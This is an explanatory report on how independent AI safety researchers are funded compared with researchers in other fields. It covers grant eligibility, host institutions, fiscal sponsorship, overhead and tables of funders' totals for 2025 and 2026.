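# Funding for independent AI safety researchers compared with other scientific fields

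## What independent research is and how researchers are paid

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Alignment research, the part of the field concerned with unintended goals, studies how to build systems that reliably do what people want and how to find out when they don't. Many of the people who do this work have an employer, such as an AI company, a university or a nonprofit. Independent researchers work without an employer, choose their own problems, publish much of their work online, and live on grants, mostly from philanthropists.

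People in AI safety use the term "independent researcher" loosely. John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide by a researcher who won his first grant in 2019, equates "independent" with self-employment, "and everything that goes with it". Wentworth also uses the word more broadly, to describe a researcher with no ready-made agenda to follow. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a $7.5 million grant, uses it more broadly still, for work outside the "frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced models. That usage would include a salaried professor. Self-employment is the sense that matters for questions about money, so here an independent researcher is a person who does research without an employment contract at a university, company or research institute.

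Discussions of "independents" tend to lump together people who are funded differently. A person on a personal grant has a sum of money, an end date and a plan they wrote themselves. A fellow on a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers for a few months, gets a stipend and may formally be self-employed, but works to the programme's dates and under a mentor. The founder of a very small organisation often starts out on a personal grant, then registers a charity or company and has to raise other people's salaries as well as their own.

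Employees of grant-funded nonprofits are the easiest to misclassify. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has a contract and a manager, but the organisation depends on philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, mentions a single grant to Redwood of more than $70 million over two years. *Some advice on independent research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, groups Redwood with Anthropic and OpenAI under "industry", which is a fair description of the working day but misleading about where the pay comes from.

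These distinctions also affect how to read funders' statistics. For instance, the training organisation BlueDot Impact gives small "rapid grants" that can pay for events and travel as well as research projects, so its grant total doesn't show how many researchers it funds.

### Three routes from the money to a salary

**Universities** pay academics from "hard" and "soft" money. The University of Louisville's *Soft Money* policy defines hard money as state appropriations, tuition fees and certain endowment and clinical income, and soft money as everything else, including gifts, grants and contracts. In everyday use, soft money means salary that depends on winning grants and stops when they end.

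The two combine in very different ways. For example, Krugman and Bayingana (2025), in *Soft money, hard power*, interviewed 30 faculty members at a major American school of public health. The school paid about 20% of the salary of a professor on the tenure track (the path to a permanent post), for teaching and committee work. The professor had to raise the rest from grants, usually by working part-time on several projects that together made up one salary. Staff off the tenure track generally had to raise their whole salary.

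Suppose a professor there earns $100,000, of which the school pays $20,000 and grants pay $80,000. The funder pays more than $80,000 because the university also charges indirect costs, or overhead, to cover buildings and administration that many projects share. The Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026) gives utilities, research administration and libraries as examples. Each American university negotiates a rate with the federal government, generally between 30% and 70%, and charges that percentage of most direct costs, including salaries. The school of public health had a rate of 63%, so the $80,000 of salary brings the university another $50,400, and the funder pays $130,400 in all.

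In this example, a 63% rate means that overhead takes 39% of the grant, not 63%. The share is often lower in practice, because some costs, such as equipment, carry no overhead. Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026) reports that overhead made up 28% of the $34 billion awarded in the 2025 fiscal year by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research. In February 2025 the NIH announced a flat 15% overhead rate, which a federal court blocked. The government has since given up its appeals but has included the cap again in its 2027 budget request, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026), a report from a federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

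The overhead pays for a host institution, which signs the grant agreement, receives the money and employs the researcher. The host provides an office, a payroll department and, in some places, salary cover when grants fall short. Stanford Medicine's *2.5.C. Funding*, a policy for research-focused medical faculty, makes the department responsible for any base salary that outside money does not cover. By contrast, one junior staff member at the school of public health said they would not get paid the following month if their only project stopped.

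The public health school is also towards the far end of the range. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Sponsored Program Salary Support to Medical School Faculty in 2009* (2011) found that grants and contracts covered on average 29% of salary for research-active faculty with medical degrees and 49% for those without. These figures are old, and the averages may include many people at 100%, but they suggest that living entirely on grants was not the norm even in medicine.

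**At a company** such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, a safety researcher draws a salary from the general budget, which comes from customers and investors. The researcher doesn't apply for grants, and there is no separate charge for overhead because the company already pays for the office and computers. But the researcher depends on one employer's priorities, and managers can redirect or close a team. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes AI companies doing more and more of the work of making models safe, which universities might once have done. Companies also give some grants, such as OpenAI's $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body.

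**With a personal grant**, a donor gives to a fund, the fund's managers approve an application, and the money goes to the researcher directly or through a charity. Wentworth quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018, spent about a year trying different things, and received his first grant in late 2019. By 2021 he could write an application in about a day, but only because he had already spent much longer publishing his ideas online, where grantmakers could read them.

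When the money goes directly to the researcher, nobody adds 63%, and a grant of $80,000 costs the funder $80,000. It is worth less to the researcher than a salary of $80,000, because it may have to cover health insurance, a desk, computing, a pension and the gap before the next grant. A university or company would provide much of this on top of pay. Comparing a personal grant with a salary therefore overstates what the researcher earns, and comparing it with the full cost of a university researcher overstates what the funder saves. The arrangement puts some people off. *Grantees: how do you structure your finances and career*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes full-time grant-funded research as enticing but finds it hard to picture how personal finance works for someone who is not a "traditional W-2 employee" (the W-2 is the American tax form for staff). It suggests that a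 one-year grant might suit a new graduate better than somebody in mid-career.

### Grants, and who gives them

A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose and does not expect back. A fellowship supports a particular person for a fixed period, often with a place on a programme. Some funders take applications all year. Others issue a request for proposals, which is a public call for applications on stated subjects. Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, ran three on AI safety in 2026, covering trustworthy AI, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and the safety of many AI systems interacting. Other funders mostly look for grantees themselves and do not consider unsolicited applications.

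In regranting, a funder gives a chosen person a budget to award as grants on their own judgement. This is quick and lets that person fund people a committee has never heard of. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 regranters, whom it calls Speculators.

A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers a grant for a person or project with no legal entity of its own. This lets independent researchers receive grants from the funders that pay only organisations. Unlike a host institution, a fiscal sponsor does not have to employ the researcher.

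Manifund profiles thirteen funders, including itself, and warns that many of its figures are best guesses. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest and mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit interested in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation, based in the UK with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, uses the S-process, which combines several evaluators' rankings with the funders' trust in each evaluator. Lightcone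 Commons, which launched in July 2026, runs a streamlined S-process for a group of donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) quickly fills urgent gaps. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, supports mostly academic research. BlueDot Impact began making fast grants at scale in 2026, to individuals and new projects. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, backs individuals and young organisations. Manifund runs a website where anyone can publicly post a proposal for donors and regrantors to fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), Wentworth's funder, made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. The Transformative AI Fund has replaced it.

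### What to compare, and with whom

This system can be compared with the rest of science in three ways. The first is availability, which covers how much money there is, who is eligible for it, and how likely an applicant is to get it. The usual measure of that likelihood is the success rate, the number of grants awarded divided by the number of applications considered. Success rates can be hard to compare because funders count both numbers differently. For example, a fund that receives 100 applications, discards 50 as off-topic and funds 10 can truthfully report a success rate of 10% or 20%, depending on whether it counts the discarded applications.

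Concentration is how few funders the money comes from. Economists measure it by squaring each funder's share of the total and adding up the squares, which gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index. A single funder scores 1 and ten equal funders score 0.1. If one funder gives 70% and three others give 10% each, the result is 0.52, about the same as for two equal funders, despite there being four. Counting names can also mislead because one person may give through several funders. Moskovitz funds Coefficient Giving, and he also put money into SFF's main 2026 round and the first round of Lightcone Commons.

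Uncertainty is how long support lasts, whether it is likely to continue, and how much warning a researcher gets if it won't.

"Other fields" is too broad a comparison, because fields pay people differently. Mathematicians in the United States are paid very differently from researchers at a school of public health. Their main federal funder is the National Science Foundation (NSF). Iowa State University's *Effort Reporting Requirements* (2023) quotes NSF rules that treat research as "one of the normal functions of faculty members", which the university salary already covers. A professor can generally charge no more than two months' salary a year across all NSF grants, and University of Colorado Boulder guidance adds that anything above this needs NSF's specific approval. A mathematician whose application fails may lose summer pay or money for a student, but keeps the job. In the humanities,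 too, the university usually funds permanent posts from its own budget, and an outside grant or fellowship typically pays for time away from teaching, perhaps to finish a book.

The closest parallel is the research-track post in biomedicine and public health. *Obtaining a faculty position in STEM at a research-intensive institution* says that scientists in these posts must usually bring in part or all of their salary and have no long-term job security. Their position is much like that of an independent AI safety researcher, except that they have a host institution and can spread their salary over several projects, which someone living on a single personal grant cannot do. The staff Krugman and Bayingana interviewed spread theirs because any one project might stop.

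## Who is allowed to receive a grant

Most research funders pay a host institution rather than the researcher. A person with no employer therefore has no organisation to name on the application form.

Funders have practical reasons for giving grants to institutions rather than individuals. A public agency has to account for taxpayers' money, and a university has audited accounts, a finance office and enough assets to repay a grant if something goes wrong. It can also run an ethics review, investigate misconduct, and find someone to finish the work if the lead researcher falls ill. A funder that pays a person directly has to do more of the checking itself, and is unlikely to recover money the person has already spent on rent. Some of these reasons are weaker in AI safety, where a project may need only a laptop and paid access to a model, but the legal and accounting reasons are just as strong.

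An unaffiliated researcher can get around this problem by persuading an organisation to hire them for the length of the project, or by working as a consultant on someone else's grant. They can also register a company or charity, or find a fiscal sponsor to receive the money for them. Or they can apply only to funders that pay individuals, which is realistic in AI safety.

### The Alignment Project's rules

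The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants independent researchers to apply to its Alignment Project, but it pays the grants to organisations. The fund offers £50,000 to £1 million per project. AISI awarded over £27 million in the first round and thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers to applicants, gives the fullest account of the terms.

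AISI requires applicants to be affiliated with an academic institution, research body, nonprofit or company, and defines affiliation as an employment contract with the host organisation for the duration of the funding. An honorary or visiting title presumably wouldn't count. The rule could also exclude university staff on short contracts. For example, a postdoctoral researcher with eight months left on their contract could not lead a one-year project unless the university extended it.

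PhD students usually cannot lead a project either, because universities typically don't employ them. They can join as collaborators, and the grant can pay for their work on the project, though not for a whole four-year PhD. If a student had applied as leader and reached the shortlist, AISI planned to ask for an employed member of the team to lead instead. Dutch and Scandinavian universities, however, often employ their doctoral students, so those students could qualify as leaders.

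The funders sign the agreement only with the host. The host receives the money, pays any collaborators and bears the risk that they won't do their part. If the researcher changes university, the agreement ends and the researcher can't take the money with them. If the team can't finish the work, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. Applicants typically can't negotiate these terms.

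AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the host has reported on its milestones. If a project costs £10,000 a month and starts in January, and the payment for January arrives at the end of February, the host will by then have spent £20,000 of its own money. A university could easily cover this, but a two-person charity might not have £20,000, and a researcher with no host would have to work for two months without income. AISI may make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances, which it judges case by case.

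These terms seem to conflict with what AISI told independent researchers. One applicant asked about the best path for unaffiliated people who want to leave company jobs for research. AISI replied that independent researchers were welcome and would "usually be paired with a sponsoring organisation to receive and manage the grant". But a lead applicant needs an employment contract with the host, and receiving and managing a grant does not make an organisation the researcher's employer. In another answer, AISI wrote only that it "may" match researchers with a host, depending on the case.

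AISI's employment rule could be reconciled with its pairing of independent researchers with sponsors in a few ways. The sponsor might act as an ordinary host and hire the researcher, who would then not be independent during the project. AISI might waive the rule for researchers it has paired with a sponsor. Or the researcher might join as a collaborator, a role open to individual consultants, on a project led by someone with an employment contract. AISI's answers are compatible with all three, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to quit a job.

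AISI's guidance is unclear about whether independent researchers could apply to the Alignment Project without a host organisation. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had to name an organisation, give its legal registration number and confirm that they had authority to start an application on its behalf. Yet the same document lists "independent researcher" as an example of an applicant's organisational status, and AISI's *How to apply* opens the fund to any "independent team worldwide". Independent researchers could probably do the funded work, but only if an organisation agreed to receive the grant on their behalf. Those without a host had little time to find one, because applications were open for only six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025.

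Registering a company might have technically satisfied the employment rule, since a founder can be an employee of their own company. But AISI checks each organisation's finances and drops applications that show instability, and a new company has no financial record. For-profit applicants may also get venture capital, in exchange for part of the company, instead of the grant a nonprofit would get.

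### Funders that pay only institutions

Other programmes make less effort to include independents. AISI also runs a Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers affiliated with eligible academic institutions, research bodies and nonprofits. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts for AI training, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Manifund reports that applicants to Mercor's fund must be in the United States or Britain and that awards go to the researcher's institution, which can be a university, a nonprofit, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) or a small startup that does not sell AI training data. Researchers without an organisation would therefore not qualify, though those who have already registered a small one might.

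AI Forge is much stricter about who can apply. It is a joint programme of the NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, and DARPA (2026) describes its subject as "university-led, fundamental AI research". GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, sets out the detailed rules in *About AI Forge*. Only American universities and military academies can apply, so national laboratories are excluded. A research team needs a letter of endorsement signed by its university's administration. Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, so a professor may first have to compete with colleagues. The project leader must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project. The award is a subcontract between the university and Riverside Research, which administers the programme.

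An independent researcher could still take part in AI Forge as a consultant to a university team, if Riverside Research approved. But the university would choose the problem and lead the project, so this is closer to freelance work than to independent research. Universities also coordinate these bids centrally. When the programme asked what each university could offer, the University of Colorado's research office gathered material from across the campus for a single institutional response (*NSF-DARPA Request for Information*).

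### Funders that pay individuals

Several AI safety funders will pay a person who has no organisation. The LTFF did so, and its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, offers early-stage grants to both individuals and organisations, typically between $10,000 and $150,000. Manifund describes the GTR AI Safety Fund as open to individuals at any career stage, anywhere in the world. Manifund's own site is open to anyone. In 2026 Manifund also paid out a round for grantmaking.ai, a new grantmaking project that offered $5,000 to $50,000 and told applicants that "no legal entity is required". The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, also took applications from individuals and could pay larger grants in instalments, according to its *Secure AI Grant*.

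Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, used to run its own programme for people moving into careers in AI safety or biosecurity. It began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact in May 2026 and handed the programme over to BlueDot in September. Individuals who want this kind of support from Coefficient Giving now have to get it through BlueDot.

BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, which describes awards of $20,000 to $200,000, defines the money as a "fellowship grant", not a salary or a contract for services. The agreement rules out any employment, worker or contractor relationship. Because BlueDot is a British organisation, it issues neither the American tax form for employees nor the one for contractors. Recipients have to work out for themselves what they owe. Americans may owe tax even if they receive no form, because fellowship money spent on living costs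 is normally taxable in the United States. Foresight Institute advises its grantees to consult a tax professional, as the rules differ between countries.

Recipients still have obligations. For its larger grants, BlueDot Impact expects full-time work with no other job, even part-time, and asks for weekly updates. A grantee who finds a full-time post must return any unspent money. These terms make sense for a grant meant to help someone into the field, but they give the recipient many of an employee's duties without an employee's protections. BlueDot's smaller *Rapid Grants* have fewer conditions. They provide up to $20,000, which can cover living costs. BlueDot pays this as a lump sum after any necessary checks, which is far more useful to somebody without savings than monthly payments in arrears. The recipient must get written approval for material changes to the plan and send a short report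 within 60 days of finishing.

BlueDot Impact funds individuals but cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia, so a large share of the world's potential researchers cannot receive its grants at home. The Alignment Project, a British government fund, had no nationality restriction and took applications from any country, subject to its checks on the host institution. An employee of an Indian university could therefore have applied to the Alignment Project but could not take a personal grant from BlueDot while living in India. BlueDot does not require applicants to have ties to the field, but it tells them they are more likely to succeed if they have taken or taught one of its courses, or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community, which may feel like an eligibility rule to an outsider.

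### Why these grants are awkward for charities

Funders avoid university overhead by making grants to individuals, but these grants can take a lot of staff time and create legal risk. One of the LTFF's managers describes this problem in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, which was responsible for every payment. Most grants caused no difficulty, but a "meaningful share" of those the manager was most excited about were legally complex because they went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. Others put the charity's reputation at risk. These grants took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk, and the manager began to avoid considering some grants because the charity could not comfortably handle them.

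EA Funds does not break down the legal work, but charities in general may spend money only on their charitable purposes. A charity that receives a grant is under a similar duty to the one that pays it, but a private person is not, so the funder needs evidence that the money will buy research and not simply make the recipient better off. American private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, also generally need the tax authorities to approve their selection procedure before they award individuals grants for study or research. Payments abroad also have to comply with sanctions law and another country's tax rules. A $20,000 grant to one person can need as much of this work as a $2 million grant to a university, which is one reason a large funder might prefer to leave individuals to other funders.

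The account comes from one manager, who had other reasons for leaving and who calls the charity's caution a reasonable trade-off. The Transformative AI Fund is part of the same charity and still makes grants to individuals, so the law doesn't make such grants impractical. EA Funds says that staff are working on ways to reduce the friction. Still, after an earlier pause in grantmaking, individuals and organisations that weren't charities had to allow extra time for a reply from most of the funds, according to EA Funds' *We fund outstanding projects focused on social impact*.

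Lightcone Commons, the platform that took on many of the LTFF's pending applications, can direct donors' grants to individuals, companies and organisations outside the United States, and does not require applicants to have American charitable status. Its standard charge is 5% on top of the grants, made up of 3% for the platform and 2% for the people who evaluate applications.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

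A researcher who wants money from a funder that pays only charities can look for a fiscal sponsor. This arrangement is common in American arts and community projects as well as in research. The researcher first finds a charity whose purposes cover the work, since a river conservation charity, for example, can't sponsor a project on neural networks. The researcher and the charity then sign a contract that covers the sponsor's fee, the budget, ownership of the results and what happens if either side wants to leave.

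The funder signs its grant agreement with the sponsor and pays the sponsor. The money then legally belongs to the sponsor, a charity, which must keep control over how the researcher uses it. An American sponsor that simply passed the money on would risk trouble with the tax authorities, and donors might lose their tax deduction. The sponsor takes a fee, often 5% to 10%, and releases the rest as the contract allows, keeps the accounts, and reports to the funder.

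An 8% fee on an $80,000 grant takes $6,400 and leaves the researcher $73,600. The funder would have to give about $87,000 for the researcher to receive the full $80,000. That is far less than the $130,400 that the same salary would cost at the school of public health, although a university provides much that a sponsor does not.

The benefits a researcher gets for the sponsor's fee depend on the contract. Some sponsors run the project themselves and employ the researcher. They deduct tax from each payment, may provide health insurance and a pension, and in effect become a host institution. Other sponsors leave the project separate and pay the researcher a grant or a contractor's fee. The funder can still deal with a charity, but the researcher handles their own tax and insurance and has no job to fall back on. Only employment by the sponsor would clearly meet the Alignment Project's requirement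 for an employment contract.

Sponsorship also makes the researcher depend on a second organisation, which must approve the work too. If the sponsor runs into financial or legal trouble, the grant may be stuck in its bank account. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, so the researcher would also need a sponsor with enough cash to pay them before AISI had paid the sponsor. A small charity willing to hold a grant might be much less willing to advance the money.

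### Unaffiliated researchers in other fields

The big public science agencies mostly fund researchers through institutions. AISI even defines an academic institution as one that can receive money from its country's main research funder, and lists the UK research councils, the NSF, the NIH and the European Research Council (ERC) as examples of such funders. But the agencies' rules differ in ways that affect researchers without a post at an institution.

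In the United States, the NSF makes its standard research grants to organisations, so an unaffiliated scientist normally has to find one that will submit the proposal. It has, however, awarded some postdoctoral fellowships directly to the fellow. The NIH also gives its research grants to organisations, but the project leader does not have to be an employee. A written agreement setting out the leader's formal relationship with the organisation can be enough. The NIH is more flexible here than the Alignment Project, which invites independent researchers to apply but requires an employment contract.

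The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers in the European Union and associated countries, ties each grant to a named researcher. Applicants don't need to have a job when they apply, but a host institution must commit in writing to take them on for the length of the grant. They can also ask to move the grant to a new host. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which contains Britain's research councils, generally expects project leaders to have a post at an eligible organisation, though some of its fellowships accept applicants without one if a host supports them.

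A university that agrees to host a researcher takes on employment duties and may have to find office space, and it has little reason to do this for a stranger. Researchers who can get a hosting letter tend to have a doctorate, publications and a friend in the department. An AI safety researcher whose best work is on internet forums might have none of these.

The humanities are the better precedent for paying people directly. The Guggenheim Foundation has given fellowships to individual scholars and artists since the 1920s, and doesn't require a university post. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an American federal agency, and the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) have also long offered fellowships that are open to independent scholars. Direct funding suits this work because a historian writing a book mainly needs time and access to archives, much as a theoretical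 alignment researcher mainly needs time and a computer.

But these fellowships generally go to people who have already proved themselves. The Guggenheim looks for a substantial record of achievement, and the ACLS usually expects a doctorate. BlueDot will consider career changers who have done no AI safety work if they have other evidence of ability. It can also pay them to find out whether the career suits them. It generally won't pay for a master's degree or PhD, because it doubts these are the quickest way into useful work. The Alignment Project is closer to the academic norm here too. AISI warns career changers that they are less likely to be approved without evidence that they have delivered work in the field, and its grants cannot pay for training.

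AI safety seems unusually open to unaffiliated people, particularly at the start of their careers. Other fields also fund individuals, but several AI safety funders do so without requiring a degree, a host institution or a legal entity, and the main science agencies offer little that compares. This openness mostly applies to smaller grants. The Transformative AI Fund's grants rarely exceed $300,000 and BlueDot's career grants stop at $200,000, whereas the Alignment Project offered up to £1 million and AI Forge's first cycle allowed budgets of up to $1.5 million. A researcher can get a year's living costs as an individual, but will probably need an organisation in order to hire a team.

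## How much money there is and how much reaches individuals

The thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin gave roughly $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Funds built for individuals and very small projects handled only about 1% of the 2025 money. Both totals are sums of Manifund's figures for each funder. The last column of the table gives the main caveat for each row.

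| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own 2025 figure is $351M, for a different set of work |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | The 2026 figure comes from a hiring page that Longview has taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The 2026 figure is an upper limit and covers other causes too |
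| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | A target for money "mobilized", which may not all go out in 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | About 14% of the 2025 money went to other causes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | First round only, with no results published by 1 November |
| AISTOF | about $15M | $40M | The fund publishes no yearly totals |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | An estimate; no winners of the 2026 calls announced by 1 November |
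| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | Includes biosecurity |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | about $10M | A rough yearly share of €50M promised over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Includes money from other funders in the table |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | The 2026 figure is mostly the closed fund's remaining balance |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | Some money appears twice |

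The table covers only philanthropy, so it leaves out companies and the British government's Alignment Project. Adding the Alignment Project's £27 million would count some money twice, because Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF both paid into it. Among companies, the chipmaker Nvidia, for example, promised in October 2026 to provide computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

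### How reliable the totals are

Coefficient Giving's $409 million makes up nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. Manifund calculated that figure by adding up the 2025 entries in two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists. The main AI fund accounts for $324.3 million. The other $85.0 million comes from a fund that Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* says supports work outside its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. That work includes strengthening the effective altruism movement, which tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources, so some of the $85 million isn't AI safety money.

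The public lists also omit some grants, which makes the totals based on them lower. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million. That is more than the public list shows for the whole AI fund, even though the description of the $351 million doesn't mention policy work. Using $351 million in the table would lower the 2025 total to about $508 million, but the true total could be above $566 million if Coefficient Giving also made large policy grants. The gaps are bigger in 2026 because the public database doesn't show Coefficient Giving's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

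Funders also revise their published totals, sometimes after the year ends. During two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for the second Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. The LTFF's recorded giving for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million in two weeks, when EA Funds added seven grants from the first quarter. A separate EA Funds chart shows $1.52 million for 2026. The two EA Funds sources agree to the dollar for 2025, so that row is probably the most accurate in the table.

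Annual grant totals can also differ from annual spending, because one grant may cover several years. Coefficient Giving reports the money it commits, and it recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If a funder commits $68 million this year and nothing in the next two, its reported totals will drop from $68 million to zero, even though the grantee spends about $23 million every year.

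Double counting barely changes the total, but it has a much larger effect on the figures for the funds that matter to individuals. AISTOF gave $1.75 million through Manifund's website in 2025, and the table counts this money in both AISTOF's row and Manifund's. That is only 0.3% of the $566 million total, but 30% of the $5.9 million that moved through Manifund. The LTFF is putting about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, so about half of the $4 million in the table's last row for 2026 is also included in the $45 million for Lightcone Commons. BlueDot Impact passes on some of the $25.6 million that Coefficient Giving granted it in 2025, and that portion is also counted twice.

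The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommended grants. About $9.7 million of that was in matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates from the recipients' websites that $29.4 million, or 86%, was for AI. The rest was for biosecurity and other causes, including fertility and longevity. A strict figure for SFF's AI safety giving in 2025 would therefore be about $29 million, or less if some recipients failed to raise their matching money.

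The expected figures for 2026 are even less reliable. Longview's expected giving for the year fell from $350 million in an earlier version of Manifund's bulletin to $200 million in the November version. That $150 million difference is more than six times what BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund together expect to give in the year. Manifund extrapolated the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for AI resilience, a programme that also covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people.

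Manifund also runs Trace, a database launched in August 2026. By 1 November Trace listed more than 4,900 AI safety grants, worth $3.5 billion, made by over 800 funders since 2007. Manifund (2026) compiles it from more than 20 sources, including funders' websites, American tax filings and recipients' disclosures. AI assigns most of the labels that identify a grant's cause, and Manifund warns that these may be wrong. Some of the older data comes from another donations database, whose creator calls it preliminary.

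For funders that don't report their grants, Manifund enters its best guess at a total in Trace. Trace lists $47 million for AISTOF, but individual grants account for only 9% of that. Manifund also gives two figures for AISTOF's giving in 2026, $25 million in Trace and $40 million in the bulletin, the latter based on private communications. Trace is therefore more useful for finding who has funded a particular organisation than for adding up funding across the whole field.

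### The share that reaches individuals

Two funds in the table that were active in 2025 were built for individuals and very small projects. Manifund distributed $5.9 million to 144 projects, and the LTFF made 20 grants worth $1.16 million. Together they gave about $7.1 million, or 1.2% of the $566 million total. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure for its 2025 giving raises the share only to 1.4%, so the uncertainty about the total makes little difference. If all the money from the two funds had gone to living costs at $80,000 a person, it would have supported 88 people for a year.

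The uncertainty about who received the money matters more, because Manifund's donors also support organisations. For instance, four regrantors on its site gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue. If half of Manifund's money went to established organisations, the share for individuals and very small projects would fall to 0.7%.

Larger funders also pay some individuals, which raises the share of money that reaches them. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, $230,000 for David Lorell and $202,000 for James Payor, in each case through a charity. The three grants total $690,000, which is 2% of SFF's round but equal to 60% of what the LTFF gave that year. Other grants are hard to classify. SFF also recommended $593,000 for the "Eisenstat Research Program", which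 sounds like one person's work but might pay several people.

Coefficient Giving's funding for individuals is even harder to estimate, because the $85 million fund included career grants to students and professionals, and Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a separate total for them. If a tenth of the fund, $8.5 million, went to individuals, adding this and SFF's three grants would bring the total to about $16 million, or 3% of all the money. A range of 1% to 3% seems reasonable for 2025, though the 3% depends on the guess that individuals received a tenth of the fund. Counting stipends from training programmes such as MATS would raise the share further.

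BlueDot Impact has since become the main new source of small grants. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million. Only 27 of those, worth about $12,000 in total, were made before 2026. The LTFF made just over 820 grants in nine years, worth just under $35 million according to EA Funds. In less than a year, BlueDot made about 50% more grants than that with about a quarter of the money.

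Most BlueDot grants are too small to live on. The 1,181 rapid grants averaged about $3,000, which might pay for some computing, a conference trip or a few weeks of somebody's time. The 95 career transition grants made up 62% of the money and averaged about $59,000, which is much closer to what a full-time independent researcher needs. BlueDot therefore supports closer to 100 people than 1,000 for a sustained period, and some of them work on biosecurity.

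BlueDot's *Grants* now lists 1,473 grants worth about $11.9 million, including seed grants for new organisations and media grants for journalists and other creators. The number of career transition grants has fallen from 95 to 84, and their value from $5.65 million to $5.3 million. BlueDot doesn't explain the fall, but it may have moved some of these grants into the newer categories.

The three funds for individuals and very small projects, including BlueDot, expect to give about $23 million in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. The field's total funding has grown at almost exactly the same rate, so their share is still 1.2%. Adding the GTR AI Safety Fund raises the share to 1.8%, though some of that fund's money will go to organisations. Lightcone Commons could make the true share considerably higher, because it can pay individuals and expects to give $45 million in its first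 round. It had not published a list of recipients by 1 November.

Grant size helps explain why the share reaching individuals stays low. Coefficient Giving's public lists include 232 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. BlueDot's grants average about $7,200. To give away $1 billion in grants of that size, Coefficient Giving would have to make around 140,000 of them and review the applications.

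### Growth since 2015

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, ran the field's first large grant programme, awarding about $7 million to 37 research projects. Most of the money came from Elon Musk. The institute's 2025 grants also came to about $7 million, in eight awards. That amount is now little more than 1% of the field's annual funding.

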